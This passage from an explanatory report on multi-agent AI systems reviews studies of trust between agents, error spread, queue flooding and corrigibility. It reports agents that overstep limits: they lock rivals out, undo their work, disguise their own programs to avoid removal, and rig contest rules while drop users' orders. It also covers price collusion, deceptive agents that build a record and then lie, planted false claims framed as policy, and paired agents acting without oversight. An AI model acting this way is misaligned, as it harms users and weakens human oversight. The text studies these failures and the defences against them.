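The dilemma arises even when nobody lies. Imel and colleagues wrote 60 decision problems in which every fact is true but some point to the wrong option, and they varied which facts were private. A final agent then decided from a shortened record of the discussion. When the record favoured facts that few agents had stated, two small models were right 90% to 97% of the time if the helpful facts were private and the misleading ones were shared. They were right only 18% to 40% of the time if the misleading facts were private instead and the helpful ones were shared. Averaged over all versions, favouring rarely stated facts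 did no better than keeping facts at random.

The number of agents who state a fact can also mislead a group. In the classic hidden profile, where the shared facts favor the wrong answer, removing the labels that showed who had stated each fact raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 72.8% to 97.2%. The labels had made the shared facts look better supported, even though the researchers had given those facts to every agent.

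### Trust that depends on the source

A listener faces this trade-off only if it cannot get better at judging which agents to believe. Suppose that in the calculation above the average $d$ is 25%, but half the agents would report a false fact 5% of the time and the other half 45%. A listener that can tell them apart believes the first half and ignores the second, which cuts its mistakes from 200 to 120. Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's tests, so a better judge of sources can improve on both sides of the trade-off.

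Contradictions are one way to tell lying agents from honest ones. The scouts' reports overlap, so one scout's report can expose another's lie, but nobody can contradict a hidden-profile fact that only one agent knows. A listener that drops contradicted sources but keeps unconfirmed ones would handle both tests. A liar that understood this rule would lie only about things nobody else can see, such as the vendor's sales figure.

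Models can already act sensibly on what they know about a partner. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios with three decisions each, such as whether to rely on a partner's work, check it or help with it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios, and the other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%. Six of the seven often paid for unnecessary checks, and more than half of the 108 unnecessary checks would have had no value even if they had been free. However, the instructions told the models how their partners behaved and what each mistake would cost. An agent with an unfamiliar partner has to work that out for itself. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), accuracy fell sharply when agents misjudged which of their peers was reliable, though they sometimes rejected a trusted peer's wrong answer.

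### Reputation among agents that can start again

People rarely judge strangers without help. Anthropic points out that people who manipulate others risk their reputation, and that courts discount the testimony of interested parties but protect a lone witness. These institutions change what people gain from misleading others, but they don't make anyone a better judge of truth. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose".

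A track record takes time to build. To be 95% confident that an agent's rate of false reports is below 25%, a listener needs to see 11 correct reports in a row, and for a rate below 5% it needs 59. These figures assume that the agent will keep behaving as it has, but a deceptive agent can report truthfully on 59 easy questions and then lie about the warehouse decision.

Identity is a harder problem because an owner can copy an agent or give it a new purpose. The system must still decide how much to trust newcomers. If it trusts them as much as established agents, a liar can return under a new name after each lie without losing trust, but if it gives them no trust, it ignores a decisive fact whenever only a newcomer holds it. Copies make the problem worse because an owner can have several of them vouch for one another or contradict an honest rival.

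The bike maker can avoid some of this by keeping its record on the vendor, a company with customers and a bank account, instead of on the vendor's agent. That record still applies if the agent's name changes, though it is a poor guide to a new model behind the same service. The bike maker can also ask for evidence instead of a conclusion. If the vendor's agent attaches the import records behind its figure of 40,000, the orchestrator can check the count without first deciding how much to trust the agent. A newcomer with good records can then be considered on its first day.

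## Planted errors: how one false statement spreads through a team

Import records attached to a sales figure help only the agents that receive them. In the market study, the vendor's figure passes through the demand agent and the orchestrator before it reaches the employee. At each hand-off, the next agent may catch a mistake, add one, or pass the figure on without the records. To find out which happens, researchers plant an error by giving an agent a false statement, then follow it through the other agents' messages. They know exactly what is false and where it entered, which is rarely clear when a team makes a mistake on its own.

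### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose ten agents work one after another and each gets its step right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct result is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

That assumes no agent ever repairs an earlier mistake. Suppose instead that each agent corrects an inherited error with probability $c$ and turns a correct claim into a wrong one with probability $e$. If $x_t$ is the chance that the claim is wrong after $t$ steps, then

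$$x_{t+1}=(1-c)\,x_t+e\,(1-x_t)$$

The first term covers old errors that survive and the second covers new ones. The error rate stops changing when corrections and new errors balance, so that $c\,x=e\,(1-x)$, which gives

$$x=\frac{e}{c+e}$$

With $e$ = 0.05 and $c$ = 0.2, the error rate settles at 20%. A chain that starts with a correct claim is wrong 19% of the time after ten steps, compared with 40% if nobody corrects anything. Halving $e$ or doubling $c$ would lower the long-run rate to 11%.

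A planted error starts the chain at $x_0=1$ instead of 0. After ten steps, it is wrong 25% of the time, only about six percentage points more than a chain that starts at 0. A planted error that persists through many steps is therefore a sign that $c$ is small. Its persistence gives no information about $e$, which researchers have to measure in runs without a planted error.

The formula assumes that $c$ and $e$ are the same at every step and that all errors are equally easy to catch. Agents on the same model may break the second assumption because they share blind spots. Suppose they correct half of all new errors 40% of the time and never notice the other half. The average correction rate is still 20%, but the chain is wrong 26% of the time after ten steps, and this error rate rises towards 100% as the chain gets longer.

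*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: an upstream error spreads, a later agent corrects it, or a later agent overrides a correct answer. An agent that overrules earlier agents more readily will correct more of their errors, but it will probably also override more of their correct answers.

### What a hand-off loses

Some errors survive because the next agent cannot see how uncertain the claim was. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, trace this to the form of the messages. To act, an agent has to commit to one search query, one number or one choice of tool, so it can send the same message whether it was certain or barely preferred its choice. When that message is complete and well formatted, the next agent can mistake a guess for a finding.

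For example, the vendor's agent may have found a database column labelled "e-bikes" and been uncertain whether it meant cargo bikes only. It had to pick one reading, and the figure "40,000" doesn't convey that uncertainty. The demand agent could ask, but the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) lists failing to seek clarification among the flawed interactions behind many failures of agent teams.

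Sending a confidence level with the number helps somewhat. When Shi and colleagues gave receiving agents a signal of the sender's uncertainty, overconfidence fell in every model they tested. But a confidence level alone doesn't show what the sender is unsure about. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a stated uncertainty can be passed on without the link to the claim it qualifies. The vendor's 90% may have referred only to the accuracy of the database count, not to what was being counted. If the demand agent copies "40,000 (90%)" into a table of cargo bike sales, it attaches the 90% to a claim that nobody assessed.

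Shi and colleagues propose sending part of the model's internal state with each decision, which would preserve more of the model's uncertainty than a percentage does. Between firms, this would require the vendor to expose its model's internal state and the bike maker to run a model that could use it. A written caveat such as "this column may include ordinary electric bikes" is more practical, provided that later agents keep it. They also need to keep the source of the claim, or the orchestrator will again count one piece of evidence twice.

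### One outdated notice in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an error in teams built with six popular frameworks (software kits for connecting agents). They added a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved to the first agent's standing instructions.

They count an agent as having adopted an error if its output states the error or depends on it. Mentioning the error in order to reject it does not count. If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ has adopted it by round $t$, the coverage of a team of $n$ agents is

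$$S(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(t)$$

Coverage is measured as the average share of agents that adopt the error over repeated runs. A team has reached a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

| Layout | How messages travel | Framework and final coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent builds on earlier agents' work | LangChain 89.2%, MetaGPT 100% |
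| Star | A central agent directs the workers and collects their results | LangGraph 100%, CrewAI 100% |
| Mesh | All agents read one shared conversation | AutoGen 100%, CAMEL 100% |

The teams had only three or four agents, so it took few messages for the error to reach every agent. In the chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In the stars, the number of agents with the error jumped once the central agent adopted it, and in the meshes nearly every agent had it within three steps. Making one agent a reviewer did not reliably stop the spread.

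In a star network, an error planted in the central agent reached 100% coverage in both frameworks, while one planted in a worker reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The bike maker's orchestrator is a central agent, so a mistake in its own instructions could do more damage than a mistake in one agent's report.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. On average, corrections at step 2 came after 1.0 rounds of polluted work, and corrections at step 6 came after 3.9. However, this measure counts wrong material produced before the correction, which would increase with any delay. It shows that later corrections have more to clean up, but not that they fail more often.

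### A model of the spread

Their mathematical model resembles those for infectious diseases. In each round, an agent that has adopted the error drops it with probability $\delta$. Each message from an adopter convinces a reader with probability $\beta$. The chance that agent $i$ holds the error in the next round is then

$$s_i(t+1)=(1-\delta)\,s_i(t)+\bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

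where the product covers every agent $j$ whose messages $i$ reads. The probability $\delta$ plays the part that $c$ played in the chain formula.

When few agents hold the error, it tends to grow if

$$\beta\,\rho(A)>\delta$$

Here $A$ is a table recording who reads whom, and its spectral radius $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly the layout multiplies exposure from round to round. The spectral radius is 4 for a mesh of five agents and 2 for a star with four workers. For the mesh, Xie and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.37 and $\delta$ at 0.025, which makes the left side 1.48, far above the threshold.

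For a one-way chain, $\rho(A)$ is zero because no message leads back to an earlier agent. The condition therefore predicts no growth, yet the error still reached most or all of the agents in both chains. An error can do damage in a chain without multiplying if each agent passes it on. A designer can use the threshold to compare meshes and stars, but a low value does not mean that a chain is safe.

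The model also involves double counting, because each message that repeats the error has a separate chance of convincing the reader. With $\beta$ = 0.37, one message succeeds 37% of the time and four messages succeed 84% of the time, even if all four senders copied the error from the same place.

The estimate of $\delta$ is weak evidence of whether agents correct mistakes. The researchers fitted the model using a random codeword instead of a false claim, and an agent has no reason to reject a meaningless string. Each curve also covered only five rounds, so a close fit with two adjustable numbers is less impressive. When they fitted the model to logs of teams under attack, its predictions of coverage were typically off by about 17 percentage points.

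### Blocking a false claim, and what it costs

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the evidence against them. If the record does not settle a claim, the next step depends on the mode. The lightest mode sends the claim on with a warning, the balanced mode fully checks it if it came from a central agent, and the strict mode fully checks it whoever sent it.

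They tested it on three frameworks against planted messages, some of which presented the false claim as company policy or an urgent security fix. The table gives averages.

| Defence | Result free of the error | Result usable and free of the error | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rereads its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Lightest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
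| Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| AGrail, an existing message filter | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |

The strict mode used 2.7 times as many tokens as the lightest one and scored five points higher. The researchers also counted usable results because a defense can keep the error out by leaving the team unable to finish, as AGrail often did. Some results were worse than the averages suggest. In LangGraph, the lightest mode stopped only 58.3% of the errors presented as company policy.

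Detecting false claims without blocking them barely helped. A version that checked claims but could not hold them back or return them used nearly 35,000 tokens, yet only 3.1% of its results were free of the error.

The defence needs a source to check claims against. Xie and colleagues gave it a knowledge base they had built themselves, but the bike maker has no second source for Polish cargo bike sales, so even the strict mode would pass on the 40,000 figure with a warning. The bike maker would also be able to install the defence only between its own agents and where outside messages arrive.

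### Errors that shrink along the way

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report almost the opposite pattern. Their main results concern errors that the models made by themselves. In 500 runs on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire, two or three agents answered the same prompt in turn, and each could read all the earlier answers. An automated scorer split every answer into claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, based on how poorly reference facts and a judging model supported the claims. If $h_i$ is the score of agent $i$ in a chain of $L$ agents, they track

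$$\text{step change}=\frac{h_i-h_{i-1}}{h_{i-1}},\qquad \text{total change}=h_L-h_1,\qquad \text{amplification factor}=\frac{h_L}{h_1}$$

An amplification factor below 1 means the chain reduced the errors. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of 0.64. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84.

Part of this drop probably comes from the change of model between agents. The paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 third in these runs. Llama's average over the whole experiment matches the average for the last agent in a three-agent chain to six decimal places. Later agents may therefore have scored better partly because their models score better anyway. In a separate comparison of different orders, GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it went first but 0.326 or 0.338 when it went last, so reading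 earlier answers seems to have lowered its score by about a fifth.

Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next agent spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
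| The meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Errors were corrected much more often than they got worse. But some of the improvement came from agents leaving information out, since a demand agent that omits the sales figure cannot pass on a wrong one. These omissions may help explain why factual accuracy in the three-agent chains fell from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score improved.

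### With and without a coordinator

A coordinator that checks the workers' results should catch some errors before they reach the final answer. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, layout and task, with equal computing budgets. It reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for agents that worked separately and whose answers were simply joined together. The figure was 7.8 for agents that debated as peers, 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, and 5.1 for teams with a coordinator whose members also messaged each other.

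The 17-fold figure is an estimate of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, and not a count of wrong answers. The actual ratio of failed tasks is about 1.1 to 1.3, according to the paper. Its average success rates were 46.6% for single agents, 37.0% for separate agents and 46.3% for teams with a coordinator, so on average separate agents failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, and coordinated teams failed about as often as single agents.

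A bound in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows why 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates. If $n$ agents each make a mistake with probability $p$ and any mistake spoils the result, the team fails with probability at most $np$, or $n$ times the rate of one agent. The teams in the main comparison had at most four agents, so the ratio could not exceed four. If a coordinator catches a share $d$ of the mistakes, the limit on the ratio falls to $n(1-d)$, so the drop from 17.2 to 4.4 would correspond to catching 74% of them. The measured benefit was much smaller. Teams that checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while teams whose agents worked separately made 4.6% more.

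Coordinators seemed to reduce the information lost at hand-offs. Kim and colleagues found that agents with a coordinator failed to use something already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 24.1% for separate agents. But when workers also messaged each other, misread messages and conflicting assignments occurred in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% with a coordinator alone.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct test in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They ran each question twice, once unchanged and once with a planted error, and kept everything else the same. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the tests used three Qwen models in six layouts, including a chain, a debate, a hierarchy and a mesh. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent received a false fact, and by about 2 to 4 points when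 only one agent did.

This is probably because the other agents still had correct information when only one had the error. If every agent reads the same false document, none has evidence against it. This would also help explain the results of Xie and colleagues, whose agents may have had no way to check whether the data source had really moved. Later agents can reduce an error's effect if they have evidence that contradicts it, but a coordinator without such evidence can only judge how plausible the claim sounds.

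Layout still mattered when everyone received the error. With one model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in a layout with feedback rounds. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, yet it lost 21 to 33 points, perhaps partly because it started higher. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* reports that large models also rarely corrected earlier errors, while small ones stayed more independent.

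Yu and colleagues also predicted how far errors would spread. They measured how much changing each agent's input altered its output, then combined these measurements along the routes messages take. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed spread, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the routes. An analyst can therefore predict some emergent risks from about 100 measurements per agent and a map of the message routes, at least where one firm runs the whole team.

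### Do planted errors behave like natural ones?

Where researchers plant an error affects how readily a team accepts it. Xie and colleagues found near-total spread when they planted the error in an agent's standing instructions, which developers expect it to follow and which it may reread at every turn. When they inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it usually corrupted fewer than 12% of final results, although the rate reached 46.7% in one setting. When they presented the claim as company policy, it corrupted 85% to 100% of results in five of the six frameworks. The 100% figures therefore describe what happens after an agent has committed to an error, and real errors often fail before that point.

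Natural errors also vary more than planted ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs to the point where each went wrong. Invented facts, which most resemble planted errors, started 39% of the failures in one agent system but only 7% in another, Magentic-One. An invented fact typically led to a visible failure after 5 steps, while a misread observation took 8.5, a figure based on only ten cases. The vendor's miscount is a misreading, so a test that plants an invented figure might understate how far the miscount would spread.

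In 90% of the Magentic-One failures, the agents had evidence against the error but did not use it. Having the right evidence therefore does not guarantee that agents will correct an error. The study covers only failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents used such evidence to avoid failure.

Measurement errors can make a team look worse than it is. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) rechecked an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and two of them had false information. The automated judge compared each message with the facts, and when an agent reported a teammate's mistake, the judge counted the mistake as the agent's own. It would count an orchestrator that wrote "the figure of 40,000 looks wrong" as having adopted the figure. In the runs meant to have no planted errors, the booking agent's instructions still named the wrong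 airport.

The bike maker could run a fairer test on its own agents by planting the error where a real one would arrive. It could choose a country whose cargo bike sales it knows, write a reply in the style of the vendor's agent with a figure ten times too high, and run the study 100 times with that reply and 100 times with a correct one. If 80 of the 100 recommendations from the runs with the false figure rely on it, the team corrects about 20% of such errors, give or take eight points. The other runs show how often the team goes wrong even when the reply is correct. The test covers only mistakes that someone at the firm has thought to write into a reply, which may not include a mislabelled database column.

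## Shared queues and conflicting orders: group behaviour nobody asked for

Groups of agents can also fail when every statement they exchange is true. The example of forty firms whose research agents jam the vendor's service by resending their requests is invented, but Anthropic has produced much the same failure in an experiment. The agents had ordinary instructions, with no planted error or liar among them, and each did something that would have been harmless if it had been the only agent.

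### The queue and the branch name

In tests published in August 2026, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a computer system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic gives figures for that run only, so it is unclear how often a queue gets this bad. A test of one agent might well have missed the problem, because an agent with the queue to itself has little reason to send requests so often.

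In another experiment, agents built a computer game together. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". A branch is a separate line of work on a shared program, which its author later merges with the rest. The name is sensible, but agents that pick the same name on a shared project can get their work mixed up.

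The agents also made similar creative choices. Several agents in a writing workshop, free to choose any subject, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

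Anthropic's explanation is that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the text they have read so far. If all three match, agents tend to act alike even when they have a great many options. People in the same position would make more varied choices, which would keep many of them from interfering with one another.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Anthropic also gave three agents running on the same model conflicting versions of one task, after seeing similar conflicts in real use. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched them for four hours.

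With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, locked one another out of the shared machine and disguised their own programs so that rivals would not remove them. Some agents gave up, while others worked out that their rivals had different orders, apologised, cleaned up and asked a person to decide.

How episodes ended varied greatly by model. Across 120 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce 98% of the time. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended when one agent shut the others out, or did not end at all. Groups running on Opus 4.8 or a Mythos model mostly settled within two hours.

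The 98% counts only how episodes ended, not the damage done before then. In some of the Mythos runs, one agent first won by force and only later let the others back in. A truce could leave two of the three principals without what they had asked for. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the agents whose versions lost dropped their users' orders. One agent looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

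### Other agents as part of the surroundings

These cases have a common mechanism. When an agent gets no answer from a queue or finds its work reversed, it responds as it would to any fault, by trying again, repairing the damage or protecting its work. But its surroundings consist largely of other agents doing the same, so each agent's response creates a problem that another agent then tries to fix. Because similar agents choose similar responses, their actions add up instead of cancelling out.

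An experiment by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, allows an exact calculation. Five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each can request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests add up to a total $T$ of 20 or less, everyone gets what it requested. If $T$ is larger, an agent that requested $x$ units receives

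$$x\left(\frac{20}{T}\right)^2$$

If all five request 4 units, each gets 4. If one agent then requests 8, it gets 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If all request 8, each gets only 2, but an agent that goes back to 4 on its own gets 1.2. An agent that optimises only for its own task therefore does best by requesting 8, whatever the others do, but when all five do this, each gets half of what it would get if they all requested 4.

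Selfishness was only part of the problem. Huang and colleagues told the agents to put their own task first, to put avoiding an overload first, or to do both without ranking them. The last two instructions reduced the overload but didn't end it. Some agents kept their requests high and left others to cut back.

Similar behaviour can also hurt people outside the group. In a pricing game, Anthropic gave three to eight sellers the same costs and told each to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched prices to the penny through a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching prices alone are weak evidence, since honest competitors with equal costs should also end up at one price. How high the price is provides better evidence. Huang and colleagues found rising or persistently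 high prices among three sellers in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when the sellers also had a patient personality. Five runs per version are too few to tell whether the wording caused the difference.

### Deference to titles and majorities

The study's clearest result came from a test in which five agents handled a patient's case in turn. The second recommended the correct treatment from clinical guidelines, and the third played a biased senior doctor who preferred a worse one. The fourth checked for allergies and dosing errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan. The plan was right in all ten runs when the instructions for the last two agents did not mention the doctor's standing. It was wrong in all ten when the instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, even though they also included a warning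 that authorities can be mistaken.

The designers put that description into the agents' instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a misplaced title can do, but it doesn't show that agents would defer to a title another agent gives itself. If the vendor's agent signs its messages "senior market analyst", the bike maker's orchestrator may trust that title less than one in its own instructions.

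The number of agents reporting a claim can have a similar effect. In one test, seven agents gathered a false news story from popular outlets while three others checked specialist sources. The agent that summarised their findings concluded that the story was true in six of ten runs. The seven reports came from the same popular coverage, so counting them separately was partly double counting.

In another test, a moderator had to choose a remedy for a faulty phone. Its instructions inclined it towards the correct remedy. Three software engineers supported that remedy, but seven analysts preferred the wrong one, and the moderator had switched to the wrong one by the end of all four runs. When there were seven engineers and three analysts, and the moderator initially favoured the wrong remedy, it switched to the correct one in three of four runs. So the moderator usually followed the larger group,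 which helps when that group is better informed.

### Roles and hand-offs

Role descriptions did not reliably divide the work. In one set of tests, an agent split a market report on a new coffee shop among three workers, and a judging model scored how much their work overlapped. All 18 runs had some overlap, and there was more when the workers could read the client's request as well as their own assignments. Some of the highest overlap scores came from a task that needed only two workers, because the allocating agent gave the third something to do anyway.

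In a simulated warehouse, one agent picked items from the shelves and a faster one packed them. Each earned points for completed work and lost points while idle, so the packer had a reason to start picking. The packer did this in nine of ten runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, it did so in none of ten, waiting while its score fell. Huang and colleagues count every switch as a failure. That seems too strict, since nobody told the agents to stay in their roles and a warehouse owner might welcome the help. The results are better evidence that models differ in how they interpret a job title.

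The study also measured distortion along a chain of three agents. One agent interpreted a technical report on a product, a second drafted an advertisement from that interpretation, and a third polished the draft. The second and third agents saw only the previous agent's text. A judging model scored the advertisement from 1 for faithful to 10 for invented, and the average over 15 runs was 6.4. Of the 61 distortions, 32 were omissions, 24 were exaggerations, and only five were misrepresentations or inventions. But advertisements usually omit drawbacks and exaggerate strengths, so without a comparison in which one agent writes the advertisement straight from the report, it is impossible to tell how much of the distortion came from the hand-offs.

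Some risks the researchers looked for never appeared. Two agents using GPT-4o mini tried to get a secret number past a third agent that blocked any mention of numbers, and they failed in all ten runs.

### Which instructions and rules helped

| Change | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned roles, or one agent as chief executive | Building a game, Anthropic | Little difference |
| Warning that the project fails if any step is left over | Sharing out steps, two of them badly paid, Huang and colleagues | All three runs still failed |
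| Avoiding overload ranked above the agent's own task | Shared server, Huang and colleagues | Less overload, but still some |
| Summarising agent also proposes compromises | Planning a festival, Huang and colleagues | Agreement in all three runs |
| $80 fee for moving another agent up the queue | Shared processor, Huang and colleagues | Fewer runs in which an agent was shut out |

In the game-building test, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files, produced conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still merged their work, though the games were bad in every version.

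The festival result looks like the strongest evidence for mediation, but the summarising agent also scored the agreement, so it was partly grading its own proposals. Three other agents spoke for communities with incompatible wishes, such as a performance and complete silence at midday. When the summarising agent only listed their positions, one of three runs passed the agreement threshold, and only at times. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs passed comfortably.

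Three agents needed 30 hours on a processor that offered only 20 hours at the cheap rate. An agent that had just finished a stage could move another to the front of the queue. When this was free, two agents tended to move each other forward until the third could no longer afford to finish. An $80 fee for each move soon ended this cooperation.

Huang and colleagues conclude that warnings in the instructions are often too weak and that the environment has to enforce the rules. In an open system, enforcement depends on who controls the environment. The bike maker cannot stop other firms' agents from flooding the vendor, but the vendor can limit how many requests it accepts from each customer per minute. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents agree on good practice, but says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate. If thirty-nine agents agreed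 to wait longer between requests, the fortieth could ignore the agreement and be served first. The vendor's limit does not depend on cooperation, though a customer might get around it by opening several accounts.

### How to show that the group is the cause

A bad result in a group does not by itself show that the behaviour is emergent. The obvious control is to run one agent alone, though the details of the setup matter. Huang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as planning a trip to "Springfield", a name that many American towns share. The model asked which town the user meant when it worked alone, but in a group with a planner and several booking agents, no agent asked in any run.

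The difference must have come from the planner's job description rather than from the group, because the planner received the request directly from the user, before any other agent had said anything. A fair control would give a single agent the planner's exact instructions and remove only the other agents.

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a statistical test that uses the record of a group's actions. He applied it to a guessing game in which ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot talk to each other, do not know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

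Suppose ten agents must choose numbers that add up to 100, and each chooses 12. The total is 120, so they all drop to 8, which makes 80, and then they all go back up to 12. Identical agents can swing back and forth like this indefinitely. If only five had dropped to 8, the total would have been 100. The group therefore needs members that respond differently to the same feedback.

The test measures how well the agents' guesses in one round predict what happens in the next, and where the predictive information comes from. Some of it may be available from a single agent, and some may be redundant, meaning that several agents' guesses each provide it. The rest is synergy, information that only a combination of agents provides. For example, suppose the next total is too high whenever exactly one of two agents has just raised its guess, and not otherwise, and each agent raises its guess half the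 time at random. You can then tell whether the total will be too high if you know what both agents did, but the odds are still 50:50 if you know about only one.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group total with its parts. If $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$ and $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess, adjusted for its equal share of the target, the score is

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

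where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions can explain.

Short records can produce a positive score by luck, so Riedl also scored scrambled versions of each game. One version mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which keeps the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. If the real game scores clearly higher than the scrambled ones, luck and individual habits are unlikely to explain the score.

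Riedl ran 600 games with GPT-4.1 and found signs of synergy on average. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold on this measure, no more than chance would produce. Because the evidence comes from pooling hundreds of games, the bike maker could not use the test to determine whether one particular group of agents showed synergy.

Instructions changed how the groups coordinated. With basic instructions, or with a different personality for each agent, the guesses of three agents together gave almost no information about the group's next error. When the agents were also told to think about what the others might do, their guesses clearly helped predict that error. Yet the share of games solved did not differ significantly between the three versions. Synergy predicted success only when combined with redundancy, which suggests that a group needs both a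 common direction and different contributions. Riedl notes that the test covers a single task and mostly measures pairs, so it can miss more complex patterns.

The test also does not measure harm, and it could overlook the failures described at the start of this section. When 18 agents do the same thing, each one's behaviour provides much the same information about what comes next. The formula subtracts that information 18 times, so the score falls and may turn negative. A flooded queue is emergent in that tests of single agents would not find it, but it may involve no synergy. A better way to detect it would be to add agents one at a time and watch when the queue starts to fail.

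### Agents that defer alone but not together

A group can provably lack a safety property that all its members have. An agent is corrigible if it allows people to oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models an agent that is unsure whether its action would be good. The agent can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off.

Suppose an agent can sign a warehouse lease that is equally likely to earn the bike maker 10 or lose it 10. Signing is worth 0 on average, and so is switching off. Waiting for a manager who knows the market and approves only a good lease is worth 5 on average, so the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to defer.

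That reason weakens if the manager makes mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, assume that the agent's belief about the value of its action follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that $\beta$ measures how error-prone the manager is. They prove that the agent is corrigible exactly when

$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

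An agent therefore defers more readily if it is less certain or the manager is more reliable.

They then add a second agent. Each agent controls one advertising campaign, and a manager who sometimes makes mistakes oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with $\sigma$ and $\beta$ equal to 1. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. The table shows what the first agent expects from each choice.

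| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait for the manager | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap its own campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second agent scraps its campaign, the first is effectively alone and prefers to wait. If the second agent launches or waits, the first prefers to launch, because waiting would let the manager run only the second campaign, which the first agent considers harmful. The second agent reasons in a similar way. Although each agent is corrigible on its own, the pair is not, because the only stable outcome in which neither randomizes is that both launch without asking. Each agent would expect to do better if both waited.

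The example is fragile. The agents' 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5, so even alone they only narrowly prefer to wait. The result also depends on the manager making mistakes, because an agent that expected the manager always to choose correctly would lose nothing by waiting. But Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining the two campaigns' values. If the values add up, corrigibility carries over to a group of any size, but it is hard to guarantee that they will when agents share budgets, customers or computers.

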